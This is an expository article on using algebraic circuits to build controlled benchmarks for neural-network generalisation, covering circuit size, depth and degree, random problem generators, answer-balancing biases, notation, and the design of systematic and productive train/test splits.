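# Algebraic circuits as controlled benchmarks for generalisation in neural networks

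## Algebraic circuits and the kinds of generalisation they can test

An algebraic circuit is a diagram of a calculation that combines numbers and variables through addition and multiplication to produce a polynomial. Complexity theorists, who study how much work a computation needs, have long used such circuits to ask how few operations will produce a given polynomial. Machine learning researchers use them to test how neural networks generalise. A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights, and training adjusts those weights using examples. It is often hard to tell whether a trained network has learned a general method or only something that works on problems close to its examples, especially when nobody knows exactly what the examples contained. With circuits, the experimenter knows what the examples contain, because a short program can generate as many problems as needed,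 with correct answers. The experimenter can also measure how large and how deeply nested each problem is before putting it into the training set or the test set.

Takuya Ito, Murray Campbell, Lior Horesh, Tim Klinger and Parikshit Ram of IBM Research proposed building benchmarks on this basis in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*. They posted a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in August 2025 as a Perspective, a format for arguing a position. They set out definitions and test designs but did not train any networks.

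### Fields, polynomials and circuits

A field is a set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) under the usual rules of arithmetic without leaving the set. The real numbers form a field, but the whole numbers do not, because 1 divided by 2 is not whole. Some fields are finite. For a prime number $p$, the remainders $0, 1, \dots, p-1$ form a field if one keeps only the remainder after division by $p$ at every step. With $p = 7$, $5 + 4 = 2$ and $5 \cdot 4 = 6$. *Arithmetic Circuits* (another name for algebraic circuits), a 2010 survey by Shpilka and Yehudayoff, gives the real numbers and these prime fields as the main examples to keep in mind. Finite fields are convenient for experiments because the answers never exceed $p - 1$.

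A polynomial is anything that can be built from variables and constants with finitely many additions and multiplications, such as $x^2 + 5x + 6$. Two expressions define the same polynomial if they have the same coefficients after expanding the brackets and collecting terms. This is stricter than having the same values. In the field whose only elements are 0 and 1, $x^2 - x$ equals 0 for every $x$, but it has nonzero coefficients. Shpilka and Yehudayoff therefore treat a circuit as computing a polynomial rather than a function. The distinction matters most in polynomial identity testing, the task of deciding whether two expressions define the same polynomial.

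A circuit is a graph made of points, called gates, connected by arrows, called edges. The graph has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. An input gate has no incoming edges and holds a constant or a variable. Every other gate is an operator gate, which has exactly two incoming edges and adds or multiplies the two values it receives. The gate with no outgoing edge gives the result. Subtraction does not need its own gate because it can be done by multiplying by $-1$ and adding.

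### Size, depth and degree

The size of a circuit is its number of edges, and its depth is the number of edges on the longest path from an input to the output. The circuit for $(x+2)(x+3)$ has two additions and one multiplication, each with two incoming edges, so its size is 6. Every path from an input runs through one addition to the multiplication, so the depth is 2. A tree of the same expression has a separate leaf for each occurrence of an input, so it has 4 leaves: $x$, $2$, $x$ and $3$.

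Multiplying out the brackets gives $x \cdot x + 5 \cdot x + 6$. This form has 5 leaves and 4 operations, hence 8 edges. Its longest path goes through one multiplication and two additions, so its depth is 3. At $x = 4$, the factorised form gives $6 \cdot 7 = 42$ and the expanded form gives $16 + 20 + 6 = 42$, because both compute the same polynomial. A polynomial can be computed in many ways, and the size and depth depend on which one is used.

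Each operator gate has two incoming edges, so the size is always twice the number of operations. Mahajan (2013), in *Algebraic Complexity Classes*, counts the operations themselves, which halves the size. Her survey also relates depth to the running time of a parallel machine and size, roughly, to the number of processors it needs, because a gate must wait for both its inputs but gates that do not depend on one another can run at the same time. Ito and colleagues likewise link depth to time and size to space. On a machine that performs one operation at a time, size would determine the running time.

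The degree of a polynomial is the highest total power in any of its terms, which for $x^2 + 5x + 6$ is 2. Ito and colleagues compute it gate by gate. A constant has degree 0 and a variable degree 1; an addition takes the larger of its two inputs' degrees, and a multiplication takes their sum:

$$\deg(u + v) = \max(\deg u, \deg v), \qquad \deg(u \times v) = \deg u + \deg v.$$

In $(x+2)(x+3)$, each bracket has degree 1, so the product has degree 2. In the expanded form, $x \cdot x$ has degree 2, and adding the lower-degree terms does not change the degree.

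The rule can overestimate a polynomial's degree. In $(x \cdot x + x) + (-1) \cdot (x \cdot x)$ the squares cancel, leaving $x$, which has degree 1, but the rule gives 2. Shpilka and Yehudayoff avoid this discrepancy by defining a gate's degree as the degree of the polynomial it computes. Mahajan notes that finding this true degree is far from trivial, whereas a gate-by-gate upper bound is easy to compute. The upper bound is the sensible choice for a program that has to label a million problems, but it describes the expression and may exceed the polynomial's degree.

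### Circuits that reuse a result

Under the standard definition, a gate's output may be used more than once, which can greatly reduce the number of operations needed. For example, a circuit can compute $x^{16}$ with 4 multiplications by squaring repeatedly to get $x^2$, $x^4$, $x^8$ and then $x^{16}$. A formula is a circuit that uses each intermediate result only once, so its graph is a tree. A formula for $x^{16}$ needs 15 multiplications.

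Mahajan states that a formula with $t$ operations cannot compute a polynomial of degree above $t + 1$, which explains the number 15. She leaves the short proof to the reader. A formula with no operations is a single constant or variable, so its degree is at most 1. Suppose the last operation of a larger formula joins two parts with $t_1$ and $t_2$ operations, and that the bound holds for both parts. Their degrees are then at most $t_1 + 1$ and $t_2 + 1$. Multiplying the parts adds their degrees, giving at most $t_1 + t_2 + 2$, and adding the parts cannot give a higher degree. The whole formula has $t = t_1 + t_2 + 1$ operations, so its degree is at most $t + 1$. Reaching degree 16 therefore takes at least 15 operations, and multiplying sixteen copies of $x$ together takes exactly 15.

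With reuse, $n$ squarings produce $x^{2^n}$, while a formula needs $2^n - 1$ multiplications, so $x^{1024}$ takes 10 multiplications with reuse and 1,023 without. Reuse reduces the size but not the depth. For $x^{16}$, a formula that multiplies the sixteen copies of $x$ in a balanced tree has depth 4, the same as repeated squaring.

Ito and colleagues rule out this kind of reuse, though they say little about it. They define an operator gate as having one outgoing edge, or none if it is the output. A variable may feed several gates, but the result of an addition or multiplication goes to at most one. Their circuits are therefore formulas as far as the operators are concerned, and repeated squaring is excluded. The restriction is natural enough for a network that reads its problems as text, because a plain written expression has no name for an intermediate result, so a result used twice has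 to be written out twice.

Problems restricted to formulas, however, never require a network to compute a value once, store it and reuse it, which is a large part of what ordinary programs do. The restriction also ties degree to size. By Mahajan's bound, a formula with $s$ edges has degree at most $s/2 + 1$, so problems of high degree must also be large.

### From memorised phrases to new circuits

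Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which for a written expression might be digits, letters, brackets and operator signs. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets each position gather information from other positions, with weights that the network computes from their contents. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the design with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output and in which no position can use information from later ones. Most large language models keep only the decoder, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The basic design does not specify which brackets match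 or what to evaluate first, so the network has to learn this from its examples.

In-distribution testing checks whether a network has generalised by using fresh problems drawn by the same rule as the training problems. Out-of-distribution testing draws them by a different rule and can give very different results. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, describe this difference for SCAN, a data set in which a network translates commands such as "jump around right" into sequences of actions. When Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who created SCAN, divided the commands at random between training and testing, their networks scored almost perfectly. The same kinds of network did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences than the training set did, or combined words that the networks had learned only in isolation.

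Those two failures correspond to two abilities that philosophers and psychologists had debated long before. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against the view that the mind is fundamentally a network of simple units joined by weighted connections, with no structured symbols to operate on. One of their arguments, from productivity, was that a speaker can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, which a finite mind could do only by building the meanings of long expressions from the meanings of their parts. Some connectionists rejected the premise that this ability is unlimited. David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out how badly people cope with a sentence like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory, since other nested sentences are easy to understand,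 but they did not want their case to depend on an idealisation their opponents rejected.

So they turned to systematicity, which needs no appeal to infinity. Someone who had learned English from a giant phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But no real speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and the obvious explanation is that both sentences, and both thoughts, have the same parts in a different arrangement. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to implement structured representations in networks, so the two camps could not really be disagreeing about structure. The objection counts against the conclusion about minds, but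 we can still test for the two abilities.

Hupkes and colleagues turned systematicity and productivity into rules for dividing data. For systematicity, the training set contains items $a$ and $b$ only in separate contexts, and the test set combines them. For productivity, the training set contains shorter sequences and the test set longer ones. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) still reports separate scores for each.

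Ito and colleagues apply both kinds of generalisation to circuits. Systematic generalisation keeps size and depth fixed and changes the rule that picks the inputs, the operators or both. Productive generalisation changes size and depth, so that no combination of the two occurs in both training and testing. Suppose all training problems have 4 edges and depth 2, and the number 7 appears in additions but never as a direct input to a multiplication. Then $(3+2) \cdot 7$ is a systematic test, because only the pairing of 7 with multiplication is new. The problem $((3+2) \cdot 7 + 1) \cdot 4$ has 8 edges and depth 4, so it is a productive test. Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked that assuming unlimited capacity rules out tricks such as storing every question with its answer. A productive test also rules them out, because it can always go beyond the training set, however large that set is.

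### Why count gates at all?

Ito and colleagues complain that most existing reasoning benchmarks are ad hoc, designed without a framework for measuring how much computation a problem demands. For example, "length generalisation" usually means solving longer problems than those in training, but studies have used it for two different changes. Going from $5 + 7$ to $5823 + 7140$ makes the text longer, but the circuit is still a single addition of size 2 and depth 1. Going from a sum of three numbers to a sum of eight takes five more additions, which raises the circuit's size from 4 to 14. A network might well manage one and fail the other. Describing the gap between training and test problems by measurable properties of their circuits, which Ito and colleagues call circuit divergence, distinguishes the two.

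The complaint is fair for much of the literature, but not all of it. Hupkes and colleagues describe earlier experiments on nested arithmetic that tested networks on both lengths and depths absent from training. Circuits also obscure some differences. As Ito and colleagues acknowledge, adding long numbers involves carrying digits, which a circuit with one addition gate does not show.

They also explain why they did not choose the better-known Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No procedure can compute it in general, because confirming that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, including some that may run for ever. By contrast, one can simply count the size and depth of a circuit.

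This comparison is slightly inexact, because Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the object itself, while the sizes 6 and 8 in the earlier example measure two ways of writing the same polynomial. A closer counterpart would be the size of the smallest circuit for that polynomial, which is hard to find. But a network receives its problem in one particular written form, so the size of that form may be more useful for designing a test.

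Ito and colleagues say they don't yet know whether it predicts what is difficult for networks, and only experiments can settle that. Three of the five have since run some with Ruchir Puri, also of IBM. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small transformer on expressions of depth 1 and 2 and tested it on deeper ones.

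## Generating problems from random circuits

The arithmetic expressions in that experiment use the digits 0 to 9, addition and multiplication, and the answer is the last digit of the result (its value modulo 10). A program that generates such problems fits on half a page, but each step involves a choice, and some obvious choices let a network score well without evaluating the expressions.

### From a tree to a labelled problem

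The program picks a tree shape with $k$ operators and therefore $k+1$ leaves. It puts + or × at each operator gate and a digit at each leaf, writes the tree as a string, and computes the answer by working up from the leaves. It discards strings it has already produced, and stops accepting problems with a given answer once they have filled that answer's share of the data set.

```
function RandomTree(k):                 # k = number of operators
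    if k = 0: return a leaf with a random digit from 0 to 9
    op   := + or ×, each with probability 1/2
    left := random whole number from 0 to k − 1
    return op applied to RandomTree(left) and RandomTree(k − 1 − left)

function MakeProblems(N, k, m):         # N problems, modulus m
    repeat until N problems are kept:
        tree   := RandomTree(k)
        text   := Write(tree)
        answer := Evaluate(tree) mod m
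        if text is new and fewer than N/m kept problems have this answer:
            keep text, answer, size, depth
```

With $k = 2$, the program might choose × for the top gate, give the remaining operator to the left side, and produce $3+2$ on the left and 7 on the right. The string is then ((3+2)×7) and the answer is 5.

This version controls the number of operators but leaves the depth to chance. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) controlled both in *The Communication Bottleneck*, a study of how well language models put arithmetic into words. They listed every tree shape with a chosen number of operators and depth before filling in the gates. They also rejected subexpressions such as $X - X$ and $X \times 1$, which take no work to evaluate.

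It is not obvious which problems should count as duplicates. The pseudocode treats 3+4 and 4+3 as different problems. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the network can get the test answer from the training problem once it has learned that order doesn't matter. Merging such pairs reduces the 100 additions of two digits to 55. Merging all expressions with the same value would go too far, because without variables only ten problems would be left, one for each answer. Merging equivalent expressions makes more sense for formulas with variables. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* that random sampling often produces the same function in several notations, which biases the data, and that it can miss functions that have a short formula.

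Simplifying every expression removes many duplicates but also changes the expressions' sizes. The generator in *Boolformer* (2023), a study of networks that infer logical formulas, builds formulas with up to 500 binary gates and then prunes them heavily. If the network's task is to evaluate expressions, simplifying them first would do part of that task, and the generating program would have to recompute their size and depth.

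### How many problems there are

The 10 digits are the expressions of depth 0. An expression of depth 1 applies one of 2 operators to an ordered pair of digits, so there are $2 \cdot 10 \cdot 10 = 200$ of them. At depth 2, both inputs of the top operator come from the 210 expressions of depth 0 or 1, and at least one must have depth 1. This leaves $210^2 - 10^2 = 44{,}000$ ordered pairs and therefore 88,000 expressions. The same reasoning gives about 15.6 billion expressions of depth exactly 3.

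One can also count by operators. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, give a formula that for ten digits and two operators becomes

$$E_k = C_k \cdot 2^k \cdot 10^{k+1},$$

where $C_k$, the $k$-th Catalan number, is the number of binary tree shapes with $k$ operators: 1, 2 and 5 for the first three values of $k$. Two operators give 8,000 expressions, all of depth 2. Three operators give 400,000, and one of the five shapes, the one with an operator on each side of the top gate, has depth 2. That shape accounts for 80,000 expressions, and together with the 8,000 they make up the 88,000.

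There are only 200 problems at depth 1, so a large random training sample would contain each of them many times, and a test at that depth would measure little besides memorisation. Ito and colleagues put every arithmetic expression of depths 1 and 2 into the training set, so only their tests from depth 3 onwards measure generalisation.

### Why the answer is so often 0

Suppose that every leaf is a uniformly random digit and every operator is ×. The product ends in 0 exactly when it is divisible by both 2 and 5. Half of the digits are odd, so among $\ell$ leaves the chance of finding no even digit is $(1/2)^\ell$. Eight of the ten digits are not divisible by 5, so the chance of finding neither a 0 nor a 5 is $(4/5)^\ell$. For a random digit, divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 5 are independent, and so

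$$P(\text{answer} = 0) = \left(1 - (1/2)^\ell\right)\left(1 - (4/5)^\ell\right).$$

The answer is 0 for 27% of these problems with two leaves, 55% with four and 83% with eight. Complete trees with these numbers of leaves have depths 1, 2 and 3, so a network that always answers 0 seems to get better as the problems get deeper.

A prime modulus makes zero products less common, because a product is then 0 only if one of its factors is. With modulus 23 and leaves drawn uniformly from 0 to 22, the product of eight leaves is 0 with probability $1 - (22/23)^8$, or 30%. The leaves have to use the whole range, because if they remain digits from 0 to 9, a tenth of them are 0 and the probability is 57%.

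Addition counteracts the drift towards 0, since adding an independent, uniformly random digit to anything gives a uniformly random result modulo 10. Suppose three leaves are combined as $(a \circ b) \circ c$, where each $\circ$ is + or × with equal probability. If the last operator is +, the answer is 0 in 10% of cases. If it is ×, the answer is 0 in 27% of cases when the first operator is + and in 43% when it is ×. The average is 22%. Extending the expression one leaf at a time in the same way gives 24% for four leaves and levels off at 25%. A complete tree with four leaves gives 27%. Because the figure depends on the shape, operators, leaves and modulus, the practical way to find it for mixed circuits is to generate a large sample at each depth and count the zeros.

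Balancing the answers means keeping the same number of problems for each answer, so that always giving the same answer scores exactly 10% with modulus 10. Ito and colleagues did this for their training sets. Even among the just 200 expressions of depth 1, 37 have the answer 0 and only 14 have the answer 7, so balancing them requires either dropping 60 expressions or repeating some.

If the test set is not also balanced, the network's score at each depth should be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer. In Ito and colleagues' comparisons with looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, the networks scored between 10% and 23% on arithmetic of depth 3, against a stated chance level of 10%. They describe balancing the training sets but mention only uniform sampling for the tests. Without balancing, always answering 0 would probably score about 24%, so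 even the best of these results would not be evidence that the networks can do arithmetic.

Balancing the answers prevents a network from beating chance by always giving the most common answer, but it leaves other clues. In the example with three leaves, the answer is 0 far more often when the last operator is × than when it is +, so in a balanced set 78% of the problems with answer 0 end in a multiplication. A network can exceed 10% accuracy by looking only at that operator. The problem is more extreme for long products. A product of eight digits can end in 7 only if every leaf is 1, 3, 7 or 9. A random sampler draws eight such leaves about once in 1,500 attempts, and only a quarter of those products end in 7, so the balanced set will contain many problems with a very unusual mix of digits.

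*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) reports the same difficulty in logic problems. Even very simple statistics of a problem revealed a good deal about its answer, and BERT, an early language model, learned those statistics and then failed on the wider range of problems. The study concludes that such clues are inherent in the task and can be too numerous and complicated to remove. Ito and colleagues (2025) recommend using the generator to find and counterbalance biases, but this works only for biases somebody has thought of. The best check for the others is a test set from a different sampler, in which the old clues no longer point to the right answers.

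### Deeper problems are also longer

When an expression has brackets around every operation, $k$ operators require $k+1$ digits and $2k$ brackets, so the text has $4k+1$ tokens. The average number of operators can therefore be calculated from the average text lengths that Ito and colleagues report for their arithmetic tests. The table compares these averages with the two extremes: a chain, which adds one leaf per level, and a complete tree, in which every branch reaches the full depth.

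| Depth | Average tokens in the tests | Operators implied | Tokens in a chain | Tokens in a complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.84 | 4 | 13 | 29 |
| 10 | 173.12 | 43 | 41 | 4,093 |
| 30 | 8,509 | 2,127 | 121 | 4.3 billion |

The text becomes about 49 times longer from depth 10 to depth 30, or about 21% longer per level. A network that fails at depth 10 might therefore fail because of the depth, the number of operations or the length of the text. Telling these causes apart requires a sampler that holds one property fixed while varying another.

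Ito and colleagues describe their test problems as a uniform sample, which leaves open what the sampler treats as equally likely. It cannot be uniform over expressions, because their problems of depth 2 average 9.64 tokens, which means that 16% of them have four leaves, whereas 91% of the 88,000 possible expressions of that depth do. A uniform draw from all expressions would average 12.6 tokens at depth 2 and roughly 4,000 at depth 10, because nearly all expressions of a given depth are almost complete trees. A sampler therefore has to favour smaller trees to reach depth 30.

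The same question comes up when the number of operators is fixed. With three operators there are five shapes: four chains of depth 3 and one balanced tree of depth 2. Uniform sampling over shapes picks the balanced tree with probability 1/5. The recursive sampler in the pseudocode picks it with probability 1/3, because it first chooses how many of the two remaining operators go to the left, and one of the three equally likely choices is an even split. With seven operators, the complete tree of depth 3 has probability 1/429 under uniform sampling and 1/63 under recursive sampling.

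*Absorbing Patterns in BST-Like Expression-Trees* (Koechlin and Rotondo, 2021) discusses recursive samplers of this kind, which are common in benchmarks for software verification tools. These samplers produce trees whose expected depth grows like $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of gates, while the expected depth of uniformly sampled trees grows like $\sqrt{n}$. By contrast, Lample and Charton warn that naive recursive methods, such as giving each new node a fixed probability of being a leaf, tend to favour deep trees over broad ones or left-leaning trees over right-leaning ones. They wrote their own algorithm to make all shapes equally likely.

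Sampling circuits uniformly has a serious drawback. Multiplying by 0 gives 0 however complicated the other factor is, so a single 0 can make a large part of a circuit irrelevant. Koechlin, Nicaud and Rotondo (2019), in *Uniform Random Expressions Lack Expressivity*, proved that repeatedly replacing such products by 0 in a uniformly sampled expression reduces its expected size below a fixed constant, no matter how large the original was. A network would then need to evaluate only a small part of a problem that the data set labels as huge.

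With recursive sampling, the size of the simplified expression depends on how often × occurs. Koechlin and Rotondo show that if × makes up less than half of the operators, the simplified expression still grows in proportion to the original. At exactly half, the setting in the pseudocode, it grows more slowly, like $n/(\log n)^2$, and above three quarters it again stays below a constant. Their proof concerns absorbing expressions slightly larger than a single 0, and a single 0 can only remove more. Making × somewhat rarer than +, or leaving 0 out of the leaves, therefore makes the size label more meaningful.

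### How much the generator changes the score

Two studies measured how a network performs on problems from a different generator from the one used for training. Both use richer formulas than circuits of + and ×, so their numbers don't apply directly to these circuits.

Lample and Charton trained transformers to integrate functions and produced the training problems in several ways. The forward method generates a random function and has a computer algebra program integrate it. The backward method generates a random function and differentiates it, then uses the derivative as the problem and the original function as the answer. Both methods yield correct pairs, but forward problems average 19 tokens and their answers 50, while backward problems average 70 tokens and their answers 21. With fifty attempts at each problem, the network trained on forward problems solved 96.2% of new forward problems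 but only 17.2% of backward ones. The network trained on backward problems solved 99.7% of new backward problems and 27.5% of forward ones. Lample and Charton explain that this second network had learned that integration tends to shorten expressions, which is a property of the backward method's problems. A network trained on problems from both methods and a third one solved 94.3% of forward problems and 99.7% of backward ones.

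The two generators in that case produced visibly different problems, whereas *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) kept the range of problems the same and changed only how often each kind appeared. The study listed about 7 million formulas in one variable with up to six operators. Given 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs, a network had to write the formula. One training set covered the different formula structures evenly, another covered the different shapes of the functions' graphs, and a third was chosen for variety in both. The network trained for variety in graphs found the right formula on its first attempt in 30.5% of tests chosen the same way as its training set, the highest score of the three networks, but in only about 10% of the other two kinds, the lowest. The network trained for variety in both scored about 19% on all three. Which training set looks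 best therefore depends on the test set.

### What the notation gives away

The network receives the tree as text, which can be written in several ways. The example from the beginning can be written as ((3+2)×7), with 9 tokens, or in prefix notation as × + 3 2 7, with 5. Prefix notation puts each operator before its two inputs and needs no brackets. Lample and Charton chose it partly because it is shorter.

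Full brackets make the structure easy to find. If each opening bracket adds 1 and each closing bracket subtracts 1, the running total along ((3+2)×7) is 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0. The highest values mark the addition, which is the operation to do first. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that their network counts brackets rather than inferring the structure, and that removing the brackets would change the problem. In ordinary notation without redundant brackets, a network would also have to learn that multiplication comes before addition. Prefix notation also fully determines the tree, but finding where the first input of × ends requires tracking how many inputs each operator still lacks. In postfix notation, 3 2 + 7 ×, the operators are in an order that a reader can carry out from left to right.

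The direction of nesting can affect difficulty even within one notation. Someone reading from left to right can keep a running total in (((a+b)+c)+d), but must reach d before adding anything in (a+(b+(c+d))). Suau and colleagues had one language model describe an expression as a word problem without mathematical symbols and another recover the expression from the description. Accuracy was lower for trees that branched to the right than for trees of the same size that branched to the left.

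They also compared prose with two structured notations. The larger Qwen3 models recovered 85–88% of expressions from the structured notations and 51–70% from word problems written by stronger models. Part of this gap comes from word problems that described the wrong expression, since most of the failures in the study arose when the first model wrote the word problem. The smallest Qwen3 models did about as badly with the structured notations as with prose. Explicit structure helps only models that already know the notation or learn it in training.

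Finally, the generator has to divide the text into tokens. Modulo 10, every intermediate result is a single digit, so one token can always replace a solved subexpression. Modulo 23, results from 10 to 22 need either their own tokens or two digits each, and with two digits the network also has to learn place value. Ito and colleagues had to adjust the tokens for ListOps, a task with nested operations such as the maximum or minimum of a list of digits. Their network treats an unbroken run of innermost tokens as one operation, which works for arithmetic because an operator always stands between two neighbouring subexpressions. In ListOps, a closing bracket can come directly before the next opening one, so they turned each closing bracket into two tokens, the second blank, to separate adjacent operations.

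## Building training and test sets that differ in one property

A generator can control the size, depth and notation of problems, but the experimenter must still choose a split, the rule that decides which problems are used for training and which are kept for testing. If the training and test problems differ in only one property, a drop in the score is easier to explain, but only if the training problems contain what a network needs to solve the test problems.

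### What the training set has to contain

Ito and colleagues (2025) state this requirement formally. They start with a set $B$ of basic elements, such as the ten digits, and some operators. Joining two elements with an operator gives an expression, joining expressions gives larger ones, and the set $U$ contains everything built this way. A task $T$ assigns the correct answer to each expression in $U$. The task must be compositional, meaning the answer for an expression depends only on the answers for its two parts and the operator between them. Evaluation modulo 10 is compositional. For example, the value of (3+2)×7 depends only on 5, 7 and ×.

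The training problems come from a distribution $D_{\text{train}}$ over $U$ and the test problems from a distribution $D_{\text{test}}$. Every basic element and every operator in the test problems must also occur in the training problems. A network $M$ that has learned only from $D_{\text{train}}$ then generalises algorithmically if

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{test}}}[M(x) = T(x)] > 1 - \varepsilon,$$

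where $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the network must answer more than 99% of the test problems correctly. Ito and colleagues also define a strong form, which demands this for every valid pair of training and test distributions, with a uniformly small $\varepsilon$.

No learner could meet the strong form if it is taken literally. The five problems 0+1, 2+3, 4×5, 6×7 and 8+9 contain every digit and both operators, so they make a valid training set, but they don't determine what 7×8 is. The strong form is more useful for ruling networks out, since a network that fails on one valid split does not meet it. The example also shows that the condition for a valid split guarantees that every part occurs in training, but not that the training problems contain enough information to learn how the parts work.

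A large training set can also lack information that the test requires. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, found this problem in ReaSCAN, a benchmark in which a network reads a command, receives a small grid of coloured objects and has to output the right moves. A typical training command tells it to walk to the square that is in the same row as the circle and in the same column as the box. Both conditions describe the square. One of the tests, meant to measure generalisation to greater depth, replaces "and" with a second "that is", so that the last condition describes the circle instead. Anyone who knows English understands the difference, but a network trained only on the training commands can't learn it, because in those commands "and" and "that is" both attach the next condition to the object named first.

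The network's answers fit this explanation. When Sikarwar and colleagues changed the second "that is" back to "and" in the test commands, its predictions stayed the same 93% of the time, so it had been treating the nested commands as if they were not nested. Its accuracy on the original test was 27.3%. The researchers then built a new training set from 100,000 of the old training commands and 6,000 nested ones, and accuracy on commands with one more level of nesting was 85.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the new test requires generalising from two levels of nesting to three instead of from one to two, but the original low score was not evidence that transformers cannot handle nesting.

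The same mistake is easy to make with circuits. Suppose that a training set contains millions of expressions but never uses a sum as a direct input to a multiplication. It may include (3×2)+7 and (3+2)+7, but not (3+2)×7. A network that ignores the brackets and multiplies before adding would then get every training problem right. On (3+2)×7, it would compute 3+14 and answer 7 instead of 5 (modulo 10). The split meets the formal condition because all the digits and operators appear in training, but the training problems are consistent with both the wrong rule and the right one.

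An experimenter with a generator can check for this in advance by writing a few plausible wrong rules as short programs, such as "ignore the brackets" or "use the last operator throughout", and scoring them on the training set. If a wrong rule gets every training problem right, the split is unfair. Training on depth 1 alone would fail this check, because no problem of depth 1 uses the result of one operation as an input to another. Depth 2 is the smallest depth at which this happens, and Ito and colleagues included it when they trained their small transformer.

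### Changing the gates but not the shape

Systematic splits keep size and depth fixed. The mildest one also keeps the operators fixed and changes only the distribution of the leaves. For example, nine out of ten training leaves might be digits from 0 to 4, and nine out of ten test leaves digits from 5 to 9. If all the problems have the same shape and operators, they all compute the same polynomial of their leaves. Ito and colleagues therefore compare this test to regression, in which one fits a function to some inputs and applies it to others. A failure suggests that the network has learned the function only for inputs that were common in training.

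A stricter version withholds a particular pair, such as 7×8. If the generator checks only the leaves, the training set can still include (3+4)×8, which shows indirectly what 7 times 8 is. A network that then fails on 7×8 has probably not learned to treat a subexpression worth 7 in the same way as the digit 7. If the generator also checks intermediate results and rejects every problem that multiplies 7 by 8 at any step, the network has to infer the product from the rest of the multiplication table. That tests whether it has learned laws of arithmetic rather than whether it can combine known steps.

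A test of new operator combinations keeps the same circuit shape and distribution of leaves as the training set, but uses a pattern of operators withheld from training. The pattern should contain at least three operators, because the brackets are ambiguous if a pair is missing from training. A chain of three operators can combine + and × in eight ways. Training can use seven of them and leave out a sum inside a product inside a sum, as in ((3+2)×7)+1. Every pair of neighbouring operators in that expression still occurs in other training problems, so a network that fails on it has probably learned whole patterns of operators instead of a single step it can repeat.

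Another split puts familiar tokens in new positions. Ito and colleagues use Robert Hadley's 1994 distinction between weak and strong systematicity. Suppose the digit 7 always comes first in training, as in 7+2 and 7+5. Solving 7+4 requires only weak systematicity, because 7 is still in its usual place, whereas solving 4+7 requires strong systematicity. The circuit's shape, its operators and the overall frequency of 7 can all stay the same, so a failure on 4+7 suggests that what the network learned about 7 is tied to one position in the text.

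Ito and colleagues acknowledge, however, that order does not affect the answer with + and ×. A network that ignores the order of the two inputs will therefore pass the test. Adding subtraction makes the test harder, because 7−4 and 4−7 have different answers (3 and 7 modulo 10). The distinction between orders is lost if the generator merges 4+7 and 7+4 as duplicates.

### Changing size and depth separately

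Productive splits use larger or deeper circuits in testing than in training. Size and depth can be changed separately, but in the diagram that accompanies Ito and colleagues' definition, the training and test sets have no sizes or depths in common, so both properties change at once. If a network fails such a test, we can't tell which change was responsible.

A formula with $\ell$ leaves has $2(\ell - 1)$ edges whatever its shape, but its depth can range from $\lceil \log_2 \ell \rceil$, when the tree is as balanced as possible, to $\ell - 1$, when it is a chain. The lower limit holds because each extra level can at most double the number of leaves. For example, every formula with 16 leaves has 30 edges, but its depth can be anything from 4 to 15. With brackets around every operation, all these formulas also have 61 tokens, so one can change the depth without changing the length of the text.

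The grid below uses this fact. All four combinations of size and depth are possible, and the network trains on only one of them.

| | Depth 6–8 | Depth 11–13 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 leaves (30 edges, 61 tokens) | Training set, plus a control test on new problems | Test of greater depth |
| 32 leaves (62 edges, 125 tokens) | Test of greater size | Test of greater size and depth |

A network that passes the size test but fails the depth test can handle more operations when many of them are independent, but has trouble with long sequences in which each step needs the result of the one before. Ito and colleagues relate the depth of a circuit to the number of layers in a transformer, so this result would suggest investigating the layers. If a network passes the depth test but fails the size test, the cause may be the number of operations or the length of the text. Padding 16-leaf problems with blanks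 to 125 tokens can distinguish these two causes, provided that some training problems also contain blanks.

A network may also score lower on larger problems simply because they contain more operations. Suppose it gets each operation right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the problem, and its errors are independent and never cancel. It then gets all 15 operations right in 86% of problems with 16 leaves, and all 31 right in 73% of problems with 32 leaves. Only a larger fall than this would show that size itself causes difficulty.

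If every training problem in the grid has 61 tokens, a network may learn a method that works only at that length, so it is better to add formulas with 10 to 15 leaves at the same depths. Depth also cannot change entirely by itself, because a complete tree with 16 leaves has eight operations that can all be done at once at the start, while a chain has one. The share of problems with the answer 0 depends on the formula's shape, so each cell of the grid needs its own chance level.

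### Higher degree and more variables

An expression containing only digits has degree 0 under the gate-by-gate rule, so changing the degree requires variables. The formulas $x \cdot y + z \cdot w$ and $(x + y) \cdot (z \cdot w)$ both have four leaves, two multiplications and one addition. Their trees have the same shape, with size 6 and depth 2, but the first formula has degree 2 and the second has degree 3. A split can therefore raise the degree while keeping the size, depth, tree shape and number of each operator the same.

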